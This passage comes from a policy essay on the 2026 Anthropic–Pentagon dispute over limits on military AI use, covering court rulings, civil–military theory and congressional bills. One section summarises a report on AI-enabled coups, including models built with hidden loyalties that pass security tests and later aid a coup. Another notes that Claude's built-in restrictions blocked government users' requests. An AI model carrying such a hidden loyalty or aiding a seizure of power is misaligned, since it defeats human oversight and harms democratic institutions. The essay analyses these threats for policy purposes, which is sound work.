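3. Commanders cannot plan reliably around many sets of private rules.
4. Therefore, no supplier should attach such restrictions, however sensible its own may be.

Wildeford, who is otherwise critical of the Pentagon, finds this argument persuasive. He warns that a "patchwork of private restrictions" would let corporate boards collectively shape military doctrine. He also explains why the Pentagon was already wary. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze drone footage. Google withdrew from the project the next year after thousands of its employees protested, and analysts lost tools they had been promised.

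In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the pseudonymous military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that governments attached to the troops they sent to Afghanistan. As a planner in Kabul, he might have 2,500 allied troops in a district and be allowed to use only 100 of them in combat. A patchwork of caveats can therefore greatly reduce the force available for combat, but the coalition still operated with one, presumably because restricted troops were better than none. In an interview included in the post, Michael complained of inheriting "25 pages of restrictions" that covered even missile defense. That complaint applies much better to the earlier terms than to the two limits that remained at the end.

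The more suppliers want restrictions, the worse the patchwork would get. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who worked for the Pentagon, provides some evidence on how many do. Andrew Bowne identified 370 US-based firms whose AI looked useful to the armed forces and invited them to take an online survey, which representatives of 111 firms completed. He then interviewed 15 of those representatives, chosen to cover a range of locations, company sizes and experience with the Pentagon. Eleven were top executives.

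No interviewee called ethics an absolute "deal breaker". Most would accept a contract that could lead to lethal use of their technology, though several from start-ups would not, even with a human in control. An interviewee at a large firm was happy to make the equivalent of cars for the military but would hesitate over tanks.

The interviews suggest that the patchwork would be thin, but they are weak evidence. The participants were volunteers who knew that the interviewer worked for the Pentagon, and Bowne himself warns against generalizing from them. He finished in February 2023, before defense agencies began using Claude. More importantly, a firm that doesn't see ethics as a reason to avoid military work may still want to set conditions. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's business and accepted most military uses, so it could have given the same answer as Bowne's interviewees.

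Bowne's interviewees were much firmer about intellectual property. Several said they would reject any contract that gave the government unlimited rights to their software, and Bowne advises the Pentagon to be ready to negotiate. The Pentagon therefore already faces terms that differ from one supplier to the next, though restrictions on copying a program are admittedly easier to accept than restrictions on how a commander may use it.

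The Pentagon can also buy from other suppliers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because its competitors would accept all lawful uses.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

1. A buyer can treat a seller's terms as ordinary ones only if it can do without the product or buy it elsewhere.
2. Few companies make the most capable AI models, and armed forces increasingly rely on them.
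3. A company that a state's military strength depends on has power over that state.
4. Therefore, the state cannot leave such a company free to set the terms of use.

Axios reported that in February 2026, Claude was the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of something essential may not keep control over its lawful uses, because that leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

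Thompson goes much further. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that important, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the military, and no state will tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He calls this argument "basic and brutal" and separates it from the argument about democracy.

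The argument is plausible as a prediction of what states do, but it doesn't show that they would be right, and a dictatorship could make the same argument. It is really about who controls the technology, not about vendor limits, because a company that agreed to every lawful use would still have that control. Thompson concedes that current models don't rival the military. The government also has other ways of controlling a company. Later in 2026, it cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, as Lawfare described.

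Thayer's version is harder to answer, because the Pentagon did depend on Anthropic in February. But the remedy for that dependence was a second supplier, and the situation changed quickly. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic.

This argument also conflicts with the argument about a patchwork of limits. If suppliers set different limits, the Pentagon can choose the one whose terms suit it. It lacks an alternative only if every leading supplier insists on the same limits, and then there is no patchwork. Suppliers could converge in this way. On the day it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines.

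### The comparison with an aircraft maker

People who hold this view often compare AI companies to weapons manufacturers. In an interview published by CDR Salamander, Michael said that Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it may fly the planes it buys. Wildeford says the same of Raytheon and its missiles. Leamer cites Ford, which built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War without asking to review the target lists.

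The comparison with aircraft makers holds for the choice of missions. If Anthropic asked to approve targets, or withdrew Claude because the company disliked a particular raid, it would be claiming a role that no aircraft maker has. Anthropic says it does not claim this role.

The comparison with a bomber holds less well for ownership. A government that buys a bomber owns it, while AI companies usually sell access. Bowne's interviewees explained that they do this through a license that limits how long and how many people may use the software. Restrictions are normal in such deals. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because Claude Gov was a fixed model running on networks Anthropic couldn't reach, which made it rather like a delivered aircraft. The Pentagon can also ask for a broader license. Licensing therefore explains why Anthropic could offer terms, but it doesn't show that the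 Pentagon should have accepted them.

The more serious difference is that Claude is a general-purpose product. An aircraft's design, which the maker and buyer agree on before production, determines much of what it can do. A tanker is no use as a fighter, so no contract needs to forbid using it as one. An analyst can ask the same AI model to summarize a report, compile a file on a citizen or pick a target. Since no physical feature separates these tasks, a contract has to set some of the limits that an aircraft's design would set. Wildeford adds that engineers test Boeing's flight control software against known failures and certify it to specific tolerances, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

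Aircraft makers do set some limits. The flyingpenguin blog post *DisInfo 101* objects that military aircraft come with technical documents from the maker. An air force may exceed a stated limit on speed or load, but it knows the risk. Amodei's weapons limit is like one of these warnings turned into a prohibition, but his surveillance limit has no counterpart in aviation.

Leamer's history shows that manufacturers have not asked for a say in how the military uses their products, but it doesn't show that asking would have been wrong.

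### Refusing the terms and punishing the company

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that the Pentagon may refuse a supplier's terms. Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers, and the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* argued that Anthropic had the right to choose its customers and the Pentagon had the right to find another vendor. Most of the arguments above give the Pentagon reason only to insist on its clause and buy from a supplier that accepts it.

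Justifying punishment of a company for offering different terms also requires showing that the offer is itself a wrong or a threat. Only Thompson's version of the dependence argument includes such a premise, and even he called Hegseth's order an extreme measure. An article in Lawfare granted that Claude raised worrying questions about vendor reliability, but found serious legal problems with Hegseth and Trump's response. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calling the designation "legally dubious".

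Judge Lin made the same distinction in August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. But she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, ruling on the other designation, wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the opinion among the case documents.) This view has some merit, because a buyer that has rejected a product may reasonably keep its contractors from building that product into systems they deliver, and canceling its own contract won't prevent that.

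But the 2018 law defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product, and openly proposing a contract term does not seem to be any of these. The law also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon could have written the exclusion into its contracts. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

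Hegseth's original order to contractors is much harder to defend as a refusal of terms, because it covered business unrelated to the military. Wildeford thinks such threats also defeat their purpose. Companies learn that the Pentagon may accept a term and later punish them for it, so the rational choice is to stay off classified networks. The Pentagon would then depend even more on the few suppliers that remained.

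## The view that a company's refusal is a proper check

Anthropic's defenders give three reasons why a company may refuse a lawful military use of its AI model, and each supports a different kind of limit. The first is that the maker knows where its product is unreliable. This justifies a restriction only until the product improves. The second is that a private party is free not to take part in something it thinks wrong. This justifies contract terms but doesn't show that the terms are wise. The third is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusals have limited past abuses of force. This supports refusals trained into the model itself, which are the hardest for officials to control.

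### Unreliable weapons and reliable surveillance

Amodei's technical case is mainly about weapons. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that "we have not solved". In a fully autonomous weapon, that unpredictability could cause a harmful error at any of several steps. The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion (listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) describes them: Claude would identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for attack, and launch the strike. If, for illustration, each step went right 99% of the time and errors were independent, about 30 in every 1,000 engagements would involve a mistake. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so the same confusing scene could cause them all to err at once.

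Anthropic trained the model and has seen it fail in testing, so officials have good reason to listen to it. But the military knows more about the conditions the model will work in. Anthropic's knowledge therefore supports a warning but not a ban, because civilian leaders have what Feaver calls a right to be wrong, which includes the right to field a weapon that its maker considers unready.

That right doesn't oblige anyone to sell the weapon, though. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". A supplier that sets a limit because of reliability should say what would end the limit, but Amodei's February statement named no test or error rate.

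The technical argument does little to justify the surveillance limit. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect too much, but he would presumably worry more about a model that compiled files on citizens without error. His main objection to surveillance is moral. In an essay of January 2026, summarized by The Decoder, he wrote that democracies should use AI to defend themselves, except where doing so would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose. He listed four tools that autocrats could turn on their own citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers. He ruled out only two uses absolutely, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population. Not ruling out autonomous weapons fits his later position that they might one day be acceptable.

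The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If so, rival models are probably about as unpredictable, and the Pentagon won't make its weapons safer by switching to one. Anthropic's refusal would then keep the company out of a use it considers reckless but wouldn't prevent that use.

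### Freedom to refuse, and to say why

A company may want to avoid taking part in a wrong even if it can't prevent it. Anthropic told the California court that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Google had used the same freedom to refuse when it left Project Maven. Former senior national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic may design its products however it likes for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon is equally entitled to buy something else. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) reproduces the passage.

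It is less clear which law protects a refusal. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf distinguishes refusing from speaking. He imagines a company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service on condition that the service use them only to relocate animals. The service asks to change the contract to "any lawful use", and the company suspects that the service wants to kill wolves to benefit ranchers. If the company refuses and the government punishes it, Dorf argues, the government has retaliated against conduct, not speech, even though the company acted on principle. He points out that businesses and religious orders that objected to covering contraception relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute, not on free speech.

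Dorf makes two exceptions. The government may not compel someone to create custom expression, and he leaves open whether supplying a language model amounts to that. The government also may not punish a company for what it says while refusing. He finds evidence of a motive to punish speech in the insults that Trump and Hegseth published, such as "WOKE COMPANY" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

Judge Lin relied on the same kind of evidence in her August judgment. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that speech connected to contract negotiations isn't protected, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected both arguments. The Pentagon had operated under the restrictions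 for two years while praising the company, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had risen partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also read a government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, by contrast, saw only the refusal of a contract term. Dorf's distinction explains much of the difference, because a court will find a violation of free speech if it traces the exclusion to the publicity, but not if it traces it to the refusal. The two courts also reviewed different designations on different records.

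The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* argues instead that Claude is itself a form of expression. It compares Anthropic's training choices to a newspaper's editorial decisions and says the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to change its algorithm. This fits the facts poorly, because the two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic could have dropped without retraining anything. The argument may also be too broad. If every trained tendency is protected expression, a law requiring AI models to refuse illegal orders would face much the same constitutional objection as Hegseth's demand.

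A company's liberty is a good reason not to punish it for refusing, but a weak basis for a check on the government. Liberty protects foolish refusals as well as wise ones, and it protects OpenAI's decision to sign as much as Anthropic's decision not to. A country that relied on it would be depending on its suppliers to happen to have the right scruples.

### The duty to disobey, and why numbers matter

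The structural argument starts with the duty of American service members to obey lawful orders and to disobey orders that they know, or should know, to be unlawful. Forty-one former service secretaries and retired senior officers explained this duty to a federal court in January 2026, in Vet Voice Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026). The brief, which doesn't concern AI, supported Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain whom Hegseth had censured over his public statements, including some about illegal orders.

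The officers trace the duty to the Nuremberg trials, which established that a soldier cannot excuse a crime by pointing to an order. In 1973 the highest American military court applied the principle to Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. It held that an order is no defense if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would know it was illegal. The oaths of service also reflect the priority of law over orders. All service members swear to support and defend the Constitution, but only the enlisted oath expressly mentions obeying orders.

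The duty is narrow. It covers an order to shoot prisoners, but not an order that is merely unwise or one whose legality lawyers could reasonably dispute. The Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a stronger check on government when an abuse requires more people. A president who wants to arrest a legislature needs hundreds of people to go along, and some of them may refuse, delay or do the job badly. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025 for declaring martial law, it said the National Assembly had been able to vote against the decree so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

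Amodei applied this reasoning to weapons. In his February statement he wrote that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. According to notes on an interview, published as *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, he contrasted soldiers, who would refuse a truly unconscionable command, with an army of ten million drones controlled by a few people. Better engineering would not remove this danger, because reliable drones would still carry out such a command.

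Anthropic's weapons limit only partly addresses the danger. It forbids removing every human from the decision, so a system in which one loyal officer approved a thousand strikes would comply, even though it had replaced almost everyone who might have refused. To preserve the check, a limit would have to restrict how much force one person can direct.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need to win people over. An AI system's builders could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves, so that military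 robots passed their security tests and later carried out a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power gradually.

Anthropic's limits mainly address the replacement of soldiers and officials by AI. But a supplier could build hidden loyalties into its models, and executives could monopolize capable AI as easily as ministers could. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore don't treat companies as natural guardians of democracy. They want developers to put rules against assisting coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts, and to share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. They want independent experts to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to require these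 safeguards by law and through their purchasing, buy military AI from several suppliers, and keep any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

These proposals give some support to vendor limits, since they include contract terms. But the report relies on scenarios, not past cases, and it concerns systems that could replace most of an army or a civil service, whereas in early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The safeguards are also weakest against a leader who already controls the security services and can order subordinates to remove the safeguards. A contract won't stop someone who is prepared to break the law, but a refusal trained into the model might, at least until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

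### Models that refuse illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues develop this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review. The article is about AI agents, systems that can do computer tasks as competently as human experts. An agent built only to be loyal, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law whenever this served the person in charge. The law normally deters people by threatening to punish them. This doesn't deter software, and it may not deter officials who have legal immunity or expect a pardon.

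O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should be loyal only within the law. Developers would design them to refuse actions that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and the law would place duties directly on the agents. Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, which is practical only for a few precise rules. Current models can read statutes directly and apply them to situations no programmer foresaw.

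A law-following model would only partly help Anthropic's case. It would refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but it would carry out any surveillance that the law allows, including some that Anthropic wanted to forbid. It is even compatible on paper with an "any lawful use" clause, because it would refuse only unlawful uses and the Pentagon asked only for lawful ones. In practice, the model and the commander would sometimes disagree about what is lawful, and the clause doesn't specify whose judgment counts.

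Legal judgment is also hard for an agent that sees only part of an operation. Users can lie to it or divide an illegal task into steps that look innocent. It may refuse a lawful strike because it hasn't seen the intelligence that makes the strike lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues present their article as the start of a research program and leave many such questions open, including how an agent should act when the law is uncertain.

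### What supporters told the courts

Anthropic had far more outside support in court than the government did. When Anthropic filed its main brief with the D.C. Circuit in April, dozens of organizations and individuals had backed it and none had backed the Pentagon. By the time of the decision, the government had one outside brief supporting it, from Thayer. These numbers are weak evidence of support for the two limits, however, because many of Anthropic's supporters were objecting to the punishment.

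Microsoft, a large government contractor, endorsed the limits. It told the California court that American AI should not "conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control", as Newsday (2026) reported. That statement plainly supports the surveillance limit but supports the weapons limit less fully, since an autonomous weapon can attack a target in a war that humans have started. Microsoft also argued that using a security designation to settle a contract dispute could do severe economic harm.

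The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology defended the surveillance limit itself. In the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and its attached brief, they described how agencies buy Americans' sensitive data from commercial brokers and how AI could use that data to track people's movements, monitor their speech and profile them. They argued that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from this.

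Twenty-two former senior military leaders, some of them former service secretaries, accused Hegseth of "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". They warned that sudden uncertainty about a widely used tool could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations. They had spent their careers under civilian control or helping to exercise it, and they evidently didn't think that defending it required this punishment. Someone could accept all of their objections and still think that the Pentagon should insist on every lawful use.

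Several other groups also concentrated on the government's conduct:

- The former national security officials called the designation "purely pretextual". They argued that it broke the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are punishments imposed without a trial.
- A group of 149 former judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA, a television station in Texas.
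- Free-speech and civil liberties groups joined with the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology association Chamber of Progress in Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).
- Thirty-eight people working at AI companies told the California court that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.
- Trade associations said that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

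### Who checks the company

Supporters can partly answer the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic by pointing out that nobody elected the soldier who refuses an illegal order either. The comparison is limited because the soldier applies a legal standard that others can read, and a court-martial can decide that the refusal was wrong. A company that declines a lawful use for moral reasons applies its own standard.

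That standard may also be selective. Scott Rutter, a retired lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in Iraq, makes this criticism in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026), calling Anthropic's position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He notes that Amodei has predicted AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, yet Anthropic keeps building and selling AI as fast as it can. The company agreed to missile and cyber defense work, and Rutter says its models supported an American and Israeli campaign against Iran that struck over 1,700 targets in the first 72 hours.

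A company can coherently refuse two uses of its model and allow others. A doctor who works for an army may treat soldiers but refuse to assist in torture. Rutter accepts that Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons are legitimate. His criticism matters more if the public is expected to rely on the company's conscience. He also accuses Anthropic of writing private exceptions into contracts when it should have campaigned for laws on military AI. Anthropic says its leaders have supported state and federal legislation on AI safety, but AI safety is a broader subject than military AI.

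The comparison with soldiers is weaker when the model itself refuses. No court can try a machine, so no hearing tests whether its refusal was justified. Soldiers also differ from one another, so when one wrongly refuses or obeys an order, others may choose differently. Identical copies of a model are likely to make the same choice, so a mistake in training could block a lawful operation or remove the safeguard everywhere the model is used.

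Someone also has to choose what the model will refuse. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, whose principles include respect for individual privacy and political freedom and go well beyond the duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. Those principles may reassure a person worried about coups, but the D.C. Circuit's majority counted restrictions built into Claude as evidence of a security risk, noting that they had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

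Anthropic replied in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the product. This is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it doesn't settle who should write the rules. Under Feaver's test, officials should be able to see, weigh and remove a refusal. But a refusal that the president can remove doesn't protect against a president who plans to abuse the armed forces. The structural argument therefore works only if someone other than the company or the president decides what the model must refuse.

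## The view that legislatures should set the limits

Congress is the obvious candidate to set the limits because it can bind the president by law and voters can remove its members. On February 26, the day Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, an AI safety nonprofit, the watchdog group Common Cause and a libertarian student organization jointly urged Congress to examine the dispute. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) noted that, without clear rules from Congress, the Pentagon and the companies were making the rules as they went along.

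### Proposals for public rules

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro (2026) treats the dispute as essentially a disagreement over a purchase. Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include corporations. He objected to the threats against Anthropic but thinks a company's ethical commitments are no substitute for public policy. He wants Congress to set limits on military AI by statute and to investigate whether oversight is adequate. Under his proposal, the Pentagon would publish detailed doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability, and its purchasing rules would follow these public standards. He argues that people will treat a limit as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it, while a limit in law can become a stable expectation. He would leave the Pentagon the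 final say over lawful uses, with safeguards inside the model as a possible backstop.

In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, a March 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call Amodei's stand "primarily posturing". They doubt that one company's refusal can hold for long, because the leading models perform about equally well and the Pentagon already has dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Schneier and Sanders probably understated how hard Claude was to replace at the time, but by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. They conclude that the public should pass new legal restrictions if it finds certain military uses of AI unacceptable, and strengthen the legal protections around procurement if it dislikes how the government treated Anthropic.

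Brianna Rosen of Oxford argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that companies tried to impose limits by contract because no adequate public framework existed. She sees the same defect in OpenAI's replacement agreement because the parties negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. She also notes that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. That matters to allies such as Britain, whose defense ministry gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. U.S. legislation may not help these allies much, because their citizens don't vote for Congress. Rosen calls on policymakers in the United States and allied countries to fill the gap in public rules but does not say what those rules should be.

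David Kris, who once led the Justice Department's National Security Division, offers the most developed scheme. In *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026), he observes that companies now hold much of the technology, data and talent that defense depends on. Unlike traditional arms makers, many of them earn their money largely from civilian and foreign customers, so they can afford to refuse a government. He warns that companies that don't answer to voters can limit what the state does, and that a state that dominates those companies can extend its reach into news, science and private life.

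He suggests three remedies for each danger. To reduce companies' power over the state, the government could:

- change procurement rules, so that the Pentagon buys from several vendors and accepts fewer contractual limits on its use of their products;
- fund alternative suppliers and use antitrust law to prevent dependence on one company;
- in extreme cases, regulate an essential company almost as a public utility, as it once did with AT&T.

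Congress could restrain the state by requiring disclosure of side deals with companies in foreign affairs, extending that requirement to favors and punishments at home, and letting victims of coercion or retaliation sue.

Kris acknowledges that restricting contractual limits is the Pentagon's basic position, but he adds that rejecting private limits on the state "may require more robust public-law limits". On that reasoning, the "any lawful use" clause is only half of a reform that also needs stronger limits in public law. Hegseth ordered the clause in January 2026, before Congress had enacted those limits.

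### Control shared between Congress and the president

The Constitution gives Congress much of the power that this view relies on. Article I lets Congress raise and support armies, forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time, and empowers it to make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Article II makes the president commander in chief. Congress and the president therefore share civilian control. Members of Congress cannot command troops, but Congress can decide which units exist, what they may buy and what rules they must follow.

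In a related conflict in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep the Korean War supplied. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that Congress may determine how the government spends money on military procurement, and that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

Congress makes most of its rules for the armed forces through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that lawmakers have sometimes used the law to limit the executive. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act banned certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. Congress also controls military funding. The Senate Appropriations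 Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Huntington worried that officers would play Congress off against the president. That worry seems less serious when Congress passes a general rule in advance than when the two quarrel over a particular operation, because an officer can check an order against the rule without choosing between the president and a committee chairman.

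### The bills of 2026

Senators introduced six bills on military AI between March and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them in detail.

| Bill | Senators | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans three uses: launching nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
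| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Requires senior approval and notice to Congress for "high-consequence" uses |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Sets rules for acquiring, certifying and testing autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Adam Schiff | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
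| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Requires designs and tests that help operators understand and control weapons |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | Orders a study of how AI affects troops' skills |

Some of this legislative language is more precise than Anthropic's contract was. Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. Amodei's February statement named no such threshold. Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines the kind of record Amodei feared, listing dossiers, watchlists, scores and profiles of individuals.

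All but one of the sponsors in the table are Democrats, but Republicans have supported parts of the agenda. In the House, the bipartisan pair Don Beyer and Tom Barrett proposed writing human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee also agreed to include much of the Coons-Reed text in its draft NDAA for 2027, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee approved that draft 18 to 9 on June 10.

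Section 1647 of the Senate draft would require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. The draft also contains Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft's surveillance ban covers using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang finds this language less specific than that of the other Democratic proposals.

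The committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It also assigns important testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, so the Pentagon could formally comply while testing very little.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The update would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12, but the full House passed it by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

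The Senate bill had stalled a week earlier, on July 14, when a motion to take it up won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported. The House also attached its bill to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification measure that Republican leaders in the Senate said lacked the votes to pass there, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

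In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) was still urging lawmakers to include AI safeguards in the final text of the defense bill. The bill had not become law by November 12, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a dispute over another provision. Congress usually votes on a compromise between the two chambers' versions in December or January.

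### Whom the rules would bind

Nearly all of these duties would fall on the Pentagon. Schiff's requirements in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) apply whenever the department "designs, tests, develops, procures, deploys, or uses" a covered weapon system. Some would affect suppliers indirectly, because the Pentagon could not properly buy a system that failed to meet them.

Congress can also regulate suppliers through contract rules. Section 1513 of the 2026 act already directs the Pentagon to apply new security standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes requiring contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data. The proposal concerns access to information about a product, not what the military may do with the product.

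None of the main provisions appears to settle whether a supplier's contract may prohibit a use that the law allows. Representative Sam Liccardo came closest with an amendment that would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. It would not have obliged the Pentagon to accept a company's terms. A House committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

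The Senate's bans would nevertheless narrow what suppliers agree to under "any lawful use" clauses, without anybody renegotiating a contract. An official who ignored a ban would then be breaking the law rather than a supplier's terms. But the statutory limits would not match Anthropic's. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack, so a company that wanted that guarantee would still have to negotiate for it.

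Britain has changed its procurement rules too. Kris reports that it now focuses on requirements for "through-life support", which presumably means suppliers must keep a system working for as long as the forces need it. Such a rule protects the military against a supplier that withdraws, but doesn't limit what the military may do with the system.

### What a supplier should do while Congress is silent

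When Anthropic had to answer Hegseth in February 2026, Congress had ordered studies and reports but had written no AI-specific limits on the two disputed uses. The Pentagon's restrictions on autonomous weapons were its own policy, and ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* points out that it could simply change that policy. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

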